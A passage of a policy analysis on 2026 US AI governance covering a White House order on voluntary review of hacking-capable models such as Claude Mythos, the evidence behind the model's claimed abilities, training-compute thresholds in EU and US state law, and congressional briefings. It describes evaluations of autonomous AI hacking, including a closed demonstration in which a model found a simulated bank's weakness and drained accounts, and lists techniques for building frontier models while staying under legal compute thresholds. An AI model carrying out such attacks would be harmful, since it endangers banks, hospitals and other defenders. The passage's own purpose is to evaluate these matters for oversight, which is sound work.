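2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
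3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days therefore run until the partners receive the model, and the public release may come much later. For example, a developer that finishes a covered model on 1 September and offers it to the government the same day could give it to hospitals and banks by 1 October. The order lets the company decide when to put the model on general sale.

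Each step is voluntary, and nothing in Section 3 may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to powers claimed under Section 3. Export law is separate, and the government used it to restrict Anthropic's models the same month. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperated because they expected to fare worse if they resisted. A company that had just seen a competitor lose its best models for nineteen days had good reason to volunteer.

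Most of the remaining text concerns defence. Within 30 days, agencies had to start strengthening government systems and set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The framework by December

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for voluntary testing. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was ready and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House kept the text confidential. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it, and that the preview of the framework had reached the large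 companies but few open-source developers. A small company could therefore have built a model without knowing what the government would test it for.

Participants do not have to identify themselves, and neither they nor the government must publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did disclose in September that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive".

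The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the NSA both help set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers carry out the assessments. It also calls for public criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks. De Mooy accepts that the test itself may have to stay secret, but points to a precedent for publishing the threshold. Export rules for encryption long stated the key length at which they applied, so companies could work out their duties while the government's methods remained classified.

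The public also learned less from the Commerce Department's center, which by August had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Members of Congress were asking why. In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would influence the center's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more money. Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which also includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led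 by DNI Jay Clayton*).

By December the agencies had met the order's main deadline, and at least one leading developer had used the framework. Outsiders still had no published threshold, list of covered models or criteria for partners to judge it by. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and discussed a separate voluntary accord from September.

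### What officials could check

When the government began to change course in April, it had Anthropic's announcement, the British results, and whatever its own specialists had seen of the model. The table shows which of the main claims outsiders had publicly checked before Trump signed the order.

| Anthropic's claim | Who checked it | Public before 2 June? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out long attacks by itself | AI Security Institute | Yes | True of weakly defended networks |
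| It found thousands of serious flaws | Maintainers of the software, flaw by flaw | In part | Partners reported over 10,000 in all |
| It is far better at exploiting flaws | Epoch AI, from about fifteen benchmarks | Only separate scores | True, about seven months ahead of trend |
| It is far better at finding flaws | Epoch AI, from partners' reports and public records | In part | Unclear |

Anthropic could not publish the flaws immediately, because attackers would have used them before maintainers had repaired the software. For many of them, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by 7 April. The code does not reveal what the document says, so a reader in April could not tell whether the flaw was serious or trivial.

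Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. That total came from Anthropic and organisations using its model for free, but public records also show a rise. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May.

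The rise does not show how much better the model was than its predecessors, because spending rose too. The $100 million of free use comes to about $2 million for each of the original organisations, and an older model might also have found many more flaws with that much spending. AISLE, a start-up, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools the maintainers already had. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

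Anthropic had a commercial interest in being believed. The announcement advertised the model to the largest buyers of software security, who would start paying once the free use ran out. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat all documents released with a model as advertising to customers and investors, and uses the Mythos claims as an example. The announcement also supported Anthropic's political case that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

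The company gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, and shared the model with Google and Microsoft, which sell competing products and would have noticed if the claims were false. It also risked provoking the government into restricting its products, which the government did in June. The company is therefore unlikely to have invented its claims. Exaggeration is harder to rule out, because a company can choose its most impressive examples and leave out failed attempts.

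### Was Mythos close to trend?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, thought that people were overreacting. His *PLEASE DO NOT PANIC about the Mythos/METR graph* (2026) points out that METR's chart shows the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), which summarises his longer argument, adds that much of the gain came from conventional software tools attached to the model, that exponential growth always levels off eventually, and that Mythos was on trend in Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for general ability.

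Marcus was right about the 50% rate, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to replace an employee but less to a security agency, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack succeeds three times in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Defenders on the network would reduce that figure, since a failed attempt may alert them. An overseer also has to worry about what the model does with its tools, wherever the improvement came from.

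The index was the better objection, but it measures general ability, and a model can be average for its date overall and well ahead in hacking, which was the White House's concern. In June, Epoch AI published a separate index for hacking, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some of the apparent disagreement also arose because several early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5. One weakness of the hacking index is that much of the jump came from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic had designed and run itself.

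The British AI Security Institute's measurements did not depend on Anthropic in this way, although the company had to grant access. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The institute did not know whether this was a new, faster trend, and two models are too few to establish one.

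Britain had one of the best-equipped testing bodies in the world, but Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, still said that hacking abilities were "advancing much faster than we expected", in remarks that longform.social reposted. Better measurement had let Britain notice the change sooner, but the testing body's forecasts still lagged behind it.

### The old belief and the new one

The administration's main error in 2025 was to underestimate how fast AI was improving. Its implied view of AI's hacking ability was roughly correct when Trump took office but badly out of date fifteen months later. By the spring of 2026, at least two companies had models that could, in some attempts, do hacking work that would take a human expert 20 hours. The administration had no regular measurement that would have warned it in time, so it corrected its view only after a company made an announcement,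 on a date the company chose.

The new belief was more accurate, but officials tended to leave out its conditions. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes models that can "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input". The British tests support this for small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. Many hospitals and local governments probably have networks like that, so the danger was real, but the tests did not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended bank. Epoch AI's review, published nine days after the order, also supports a qualified version of the belief. It found that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws and that wide access would force defenders to repair software much faster, but it left open how much better the model was at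 finding flaws.

The order was more cautious than officials' description of the danger might suggest. A voluntary review of up to 30 days is a small burden on a developer if the alarm turns out to be exaggerated, and it lets the government take its own measurements. The nineteen-day shutdown is harder to justify on the published evidence, since Mythos 5 was only modestly stronger than a model that dozens of organisations had been using for two months. Wider availability could have changed the risk even if the model's greater ability did not, and officials may have had classified information.

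The order also narrowed the new belief. The benchmark covers only hacking, because that was what Mythos had brought to officials' attention. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking skills would not count as a covered frontier model. The order ties government access to the date a developer shares a model with others. It sets no conditions on how the developer uses the model internally before then, or on what the model's agents may do during the company's own tests.

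## Training-compute thresholds in law and how to watch their assumptions

The White House order of June 2026 selects models by their score on a hacking test. Most other laws on frontier AI select them by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a year would perform about 10^25 FLOP.

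A legal compute threshold relies on a belief about how capable models trained with that much compute will be. If that belief becomes wrong, the threshold stays in the statute until somebody changes it. Meanwhile, companies can comply fully with a law that misses the models its drafters were worried about.

### The thresholds and their duties

| Law | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Main duties above the threshold |
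|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Tell the government about the training, how the weights are secured and what safety tests found |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
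| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | In force | Publish a transparency report and report critical incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a transparency report; the heaviest duties apply only to large companies |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 operations | Enacted | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit of large companies from 2028 |

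Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider can contest this by showing that the model's abilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

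California, New York and Illinois add a revenue test. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. These larger companies must also send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of the model, normally every three months. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the same two tiers in New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that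 Illinois copied them too, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as that state's main addition.

All these thresholds rest on five premises:

1. Training compute predicts what a model can do.
2. What a model can do predicts how dangerous it is.
3. Few models will exceed the threshold.
4. Developers know the figure before they release the model.
5. The risk comes from training the model and not from how much computing people spend on it later.

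The laws depend on the assumptions behind their compute thresholds to different degrees. The revoked US order mainly required reports, so it would have placed little burden on the developer of a model that turned out to be harmless. The EU duties are heavier, but the Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold or add a dangerous one below it. The state definitions rest on compute alone, so they exclude any dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

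### Compute and capability

As training compute grows, a language model's errors in predicting text decline in a regular pattern called a scaling law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its defence of the thresholds on this pattern. More compute tends to mean fewer errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

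Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thinks the relationship between training compute and capability is too unstable to legislate on. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) compares models on a public leaderboard. Over two years, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which has 180 billion. Comparing the models by size somewhat overstates the case, because Meta trained its small model on about four times as much text. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much training compute, though it still scored lower.

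Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms arrive gradually, and that a developer cannot use less compute without getting a less capable model. That holds for one developer at one time, but a legal threshold may stay the same for years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^25 FLOP to reach when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules.

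DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case so far of a capable model falling below a legal compute threshold. It matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics with training compute just over a third of the EU threshold.

Even within one company, a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 nevertheless surpassed GPT-4.5 on most tests. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI got larger gains per dollar from giving a smaller model more reinforcement learning than from a larger initial training run. A legal threshold set between the two models' compute would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger GPT-5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with later models.

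### Capability and danger

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds largely agree that a model's capabilities are an uncertain guide to its risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk and compute an even more indirect one. Heim and Koessler list other factors that affect risk, including how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Hooker adds that two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training.

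The biological threshold in the revoked order shows the difficulty of setting such limits. According to Hooker, xTrimoPGLM, a model for protein data, soon exceeded the 10^23 limit by a factor of six, yet models of this kind did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A general model, however, could learn a good deal of biology without falling under the lower limit. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid that limit by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

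Claude Mythos Preview exposed a different gap, because it was further ahead of its time in hacking than in general ability. An official could not have learned this from the model's training compute. So compute can justify a closer look at a model, but it is a weak basis for deciding what precautions the model needs.

### How many models qualify

In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), European Commission officials expected the higher tier to apply to "a handful of companies", though they acknowledged that this might change. Hooker also thought in 2024 that only a handful of models would meet the EU threshold, and none then met the American one.

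Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and more than 30 by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects the totals to 2028. The table gives its median estimates. For 10^25 FLOP, the values between 2024 and 2028 are calculated from the paper's yearly growth factors.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
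| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The paper's forecasts are very uncertain, with a 5% chance of more than 306 models above 10^25 in 2028. Its forecast for 10^26 may be too high. The 90% range for the end of 2026 begins at 12 models, but Crowell & Moring, writing after Illinois passed its law that year, still counted only a handful. The law firm may have missed models whose developers keep their training compute secret, or developers may have put their money into reinforcement learning and run-time computing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

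Falling prices will bring smaller organisations over the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions, while the Commission's estimate was tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On their figures, the same run would cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028, which many start-ups and some universities could afford.

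### Who knows the figure

The EU's drafters reasoned that training takes so much planning that a provider will know beforehand whether it will exceed the threshold, as Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains. This is mostly right for a single large run. The Commission's guidelines let a provider calculate compute from its hardware as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the average share of that speed they reach. For DeepSeek's V3, a U of 34% gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24.

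U is the hardest part of the formula to check from outside. If a developer used three times as much chip time as DeepSeek, its training compute would be 9.8 × 10^24 at 34% utilisation, below the threshold, and 1.04 × 10^25 at 36%, above it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models that a developer built by continuing to train existing ones, applies the EU formula to each model but takes the utilisation for the large model from measurements on the small one. The developer also had to decide whether to count the chips that ran a second AI model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and it included them.

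*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves. No regulator has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run.

Training compute is harder to add up for modified models. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but a company that starts from someone else's published model may not know how much compute the original took. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) avoid some of this problem. They generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Heim and Koessler put ordinary fine-tuning at around 1% of the original training compute, so most modifications would fall below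 that threshold.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways around training-compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques from that paper that a developer could use to build a frontier model and stay below the limit: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of computing when the model runs. Distillation also shifts much of the computing to a model that somebody else has trained.

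### Computing after training

*Beyond Training* compares the regimes with training-compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. But a reasoning model can perform better by working longer, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the British testers stopped each attempt.

Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. To perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a model that uses these techniques would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the lower end of that range and 5 × 10^23 at the upper end.

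In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought such gains would probably not let a model skip several generations. They recommended counting only the main run, partly because later training had rarely used more than about 14% as much compute. R1 fits that figure, since its extra training took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's main run, but that training doubled the model's score on a mathematics competition. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it had carried out reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of the main run. A regulator who followed the 2024 advice would have missed a large part of the compute used to train that model. The EU and California include later training, so on this point their rules suit newer models better than the advice does.

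### The defence of a first filter

Heim and Koessler want officials to use training compute to pick out the models that deserve attention, and then to choose precautions based on tests of what each model can do. They do not claim that compute measures danger. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency fully assesses an ecological risk only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

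Heim and Koessler argue that compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud companies could check it, and it rises with the developer's budget, so a threshold spares small firms. Tests of ability track risk more closely, but they come too late, cost more, and let a company choose tests it expects its model to fail. They criticise Hooker for overlooking the purpose of a threshold.

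The defence works well against the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It works less well against the objection that thresholds miss dangerous ones, because nobody tests a model below the threshold. The EU's power to designate such models partly covers this gap, but only if officials already suspect the model.

Hooker proposes automatically adjusting the threshold each year to a fixed percentile of newly released models, and replacing compute alone with an index of several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends that policymakers make similar changes, though as a developer the company has an interest in which models the rules cover. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But it would also release models from scrutiny once newer ones overtook them, even though a model that could help an attacker in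 2024 can still do so in 2027.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Heim and Koessler also expect thresholds to need regular updates. Neither side settles whether those updates should raise or lower the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. But cheaper chips and a growing number of developers are a reason to raise them, because regulators cannot examine everyone.

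### Two ways to monitor an assumption

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the enemy the army had planned against was disappearing. James Dewar of RAND set out the method in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). Planners start with an existing plan and identify what has to be true for it to work.

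1. Planners list the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
2. They pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime.
3. For each of these they choose signposts, events or values that would show the assumption is weakening.
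4. They plan shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. They plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

"Computers will still use floating-point numbers" is load-bearing for the EU threshold but hardly vulnerable in this decade. "Few models will qualify" is both.

Leveson adapted RAND's method to safety engineering. Every control that engineers choose after an STPA depends on assumptions about the equipment, the people and the surroundings. She wants engineers to record each assumption next to the requirement it supports. A leading indicator is then a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is about to fail.

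One of her examples is TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Its designers required it to handle 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They wrote beside the requirement that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the following 20 years. An aviation authority can check this assumption by counting aircraft, and if it finds 26, it knows which requirement to revisit and why.

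For each indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption, how and when someone will check it, what to do if it fails, and the name of the person responsible. She warns against dropping an assumption that could fail just because failure seems unlikely, since people judge such probabilities badly. RAND's signposts mostly track changes in the outside world, and Leveson adds routine checks of whether the controls themselves still work as designed.

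### The 10^25 threshold as a monitored assumption

The example below applies both methods to the EU threshold. The trigger values are invented, and a real office would have to argue over each one.

The assumption is that until August 2028, general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm in the EU will have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and that the AI Office can examine every model above that figure. The director of the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, is responsible for the assumption, checks the signposts every three months and publishes the results.

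| Premise | Signpost | Trigger | Action | Reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute predicts capability | Best scores of models below 10^25 on the office's own tests | One matches the best model of 12 months earlier | Test it for dangerous abilities within 30 days and decide whether to designate it | R1 would have met this in mathematics in January 2025 |
| Capability predicts danger | A model's hacking or biological skill compared with its general ability | More than six months ahead in either | Add a separate test for that skill | Mythos Preview: about seven months ahead in hacking |
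| Few models qualify | Number of models that providers notify | 50 | Compare the number with available staff; if they cannot cope, propose lighter duties for the older models | Over 30 in mid-2025; median forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 |
| Developers know the figure | Reported compute against chip records, for a sample of runs | Records show more than twice the reported figure | Require records from every provider above 5 × 10^24 | No independent check |
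| Later computing adds little | The same model's results with normal and tenfold run-time budgets | The gain equals a tenfold increase in training compute | Test every notified model at the larger budget and propose a lower threshold | Estimates of 5- to 20-fold for techniques applied after the main run |

The shaping actions would include asking cloud companies to report large training runs, which helps keep the compute figures accurate. As a hedge, the office could draft an amendment with a lower threshold and sign contracts with outside testers in advance, so that it does not have to start either task in an emergency.

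Under this scheme, when R1 was released on 20 January 2025, the director would have seen a model well below the threshold match one that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, and testers would have had until 19 February to examine it. The Commission could not have designated R1 then, because the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, but it would have had about six months' notice that the threshold could miss a strong model. If the tests had found nothing dangerous, the director would have recorded that and left the threshold unchanged.

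Some of the actions conflict. R1 and the gains from run-time computing are reasons to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. No single figure can resolve this, because the Commission uses 10^25 both to find dangerous models and to limit its own workload. Two thresholds could resolve it. The lower one would only require providers to notify the office, and the higher one, or a test of the model's abilities, would trigger the expensive duties.

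### What the laws provide

Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it adopts on its own unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the threshold can change without reopening the law. But the article sets no review date, no measurement to watch and no value that would oblige the Commission to act. Heim and Koessler also criticise the reference to hardware, because cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 without making a model at that level any more capable.

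The American order, which was revoked after less than fifteen months, required the commerce secretary to update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Heim and Koessler thought a check every couple of months was appropriate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the governor before SB 53 passed, advised lawmakers to provide ways to replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value. The legislature adopted part of this advice. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), the state's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update the definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise the definitions, but the final law leaves that to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

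California did write down one of its assumptions, in a form Leveson would recognise. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But the law includes no signpost to show when that time has come, and the reports companies file under it will contain little about these models because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

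The fixed yearly date is an advantage over the EU clause because officials have to do a review even if nothing alarming has happened. But a year is a long time in AI. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by almost two-thirds between reviews, and the legislature still has to debate a bill after that.

No review appears to have changed a definition so far. *Beyond Training* still listed the EU threshold as 10^25 in September 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a public register of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, listed no report from the Department of Technology in August 2026, five months before the department's first report was due.

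New York did change its definition, but for another reason. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, so a model could have exceeded the compute threshold but cost too little to be covered. In early 2026, before the act took effect, legislators replaced this definition with one modelled on California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change removed the cost threshold, and California's definition does not mention distillation.

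Companies gained a common rule, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as an emerging common model for the states. New York dropped the only clause in the three laws that dealt directly with distillation, a year after DeepSeek and its American rivals began arguing about it. If the 10^26 threshold proves wrong, each of the three legislatures will have to correct it separately.

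## How the US Congress learned about AI, 2023–2026

By December 2026 the US Congress had passed no law on frontier models, although its members had been hearing about them for more than three years. In STAMP's terms, this is a missing control action, and one possible cause is a wrong process model, which here would mean that members had mistaken beliefs about AI. Members learned about AI from hearings, private briefings, demonstrations and audits. Many of the speakers came from companies that Congress might regulate.

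### Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Two of the witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer of IBM, worked for companies that sell AI. The third was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

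Altman proposed an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, safety standards with tests for dangerous abilities, and audits by independent experts. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, the approach the European Commission had taken in 2021. Marcus supported an agency and doubted that companies would regulate themselves well. Because all three testified together, senators could see the disagreement among the experts and between the two companies.

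Altman had shown ChatGPT to about 60 House members at a private dinner the evening before. Mike Johnson, a Republican who became Speaker five months later, co-hosted the dinner.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law that included an independent licensing body, close to what Altman had proposed. It never reached a vote. Two years after the hearing, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" if developers needed government approval before releasing a model. Models had become much more capable by then, so a lower estimate of their abilities cannot explain the change. OpenAI's competitors and the party in the White House had also changed. A senator who had adopted Altman's view in 2023 would have needed another source to judge whether licensing had become a worse policy or was only less convenient for OpenAI.

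### The Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators chose the guests, more than 150 in all.

About half of the 22 or so guests at the opening forum were current or former heads of technology companies, among them Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang and Bill Gates. Most of the others were researchers or represented trade unions or civil rights groups. More than 60 senators attended. Schumer closed the forum to the press and the public, and senators could submit questions only in writing. When he asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. Senators learned little from this, because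 guests could all say yes while wanting incompatible laws.

The later forums each had a theme, such as elections, copyright or national security, and a more varied list of speakers. The eighth, on risks, included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Many participants' written statements went online, but outsiders could not follow the discussion.

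Hawley called the opening forum a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Because it was closed, no rival expert could correct a witness on the record, as Marcus could in May, though people may admit more in private.

The four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, and left legislation to the Senate's existing committees. They also asked the committees to work out which circumstances would justify compulsory testing of dangerous models before release, which Altman had proposed a year earlier. In a shadow report published in reply, a group of civil society organisations complained that the roadmap favoured industry. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a broad AI law.

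### Closed briefings and the Mythos demonstration

Anthropic briefed House members more than once in 2026. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 March. They discussed how rivals copy advanced models and how sensitive technology crosses borders. Anthropic was campaigning for tighter controls on both, and was also suing the Pentagon for labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

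In April, a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a roundtable, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Members' worries included federal workers pasting sensitive data into chatbots and AI's energy use. One member asked whether the country was "engineering our own destruction", and another asked how a district could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

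By late June, Anthropic had shown Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to House members in a closed session. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, described the session to Punchbowl News, a newsletter about Congress. According to Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026), Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and the model did so. It could then find and repair the same weakness. The bank was presumably a simulation. Punchbowl also relayed Garbarino's account of a model that took 30 seconds to produce a detailed plan to kidnap a lawmaker, but did not identify the model, so it may not have been Mythos.

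Garbarino came away "scared" and told Punchbowl that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on". The demonstration showed anyone who thought AI could only write text about hacking that it could also steal money. But a single successful attempt doesn't show how often the model fails, what the attempt costs, or how it would fare against a bank's security staff. A legislator who saw only the demonstration could easily have overestimated the model. The British tests of Mythos had provided some of the missing information in April.

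It also left Garbarino without a policy. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." He praised the president's June order on AI and hacking, and backed a federal framework bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

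### Hinton's warning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a September 2026 briefing, he warned lawmakers that Congress had at most a year to act on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Pergram (2026) wrote in *Reporter's Notebook* that gridlock and the approaching elections might delay any response.

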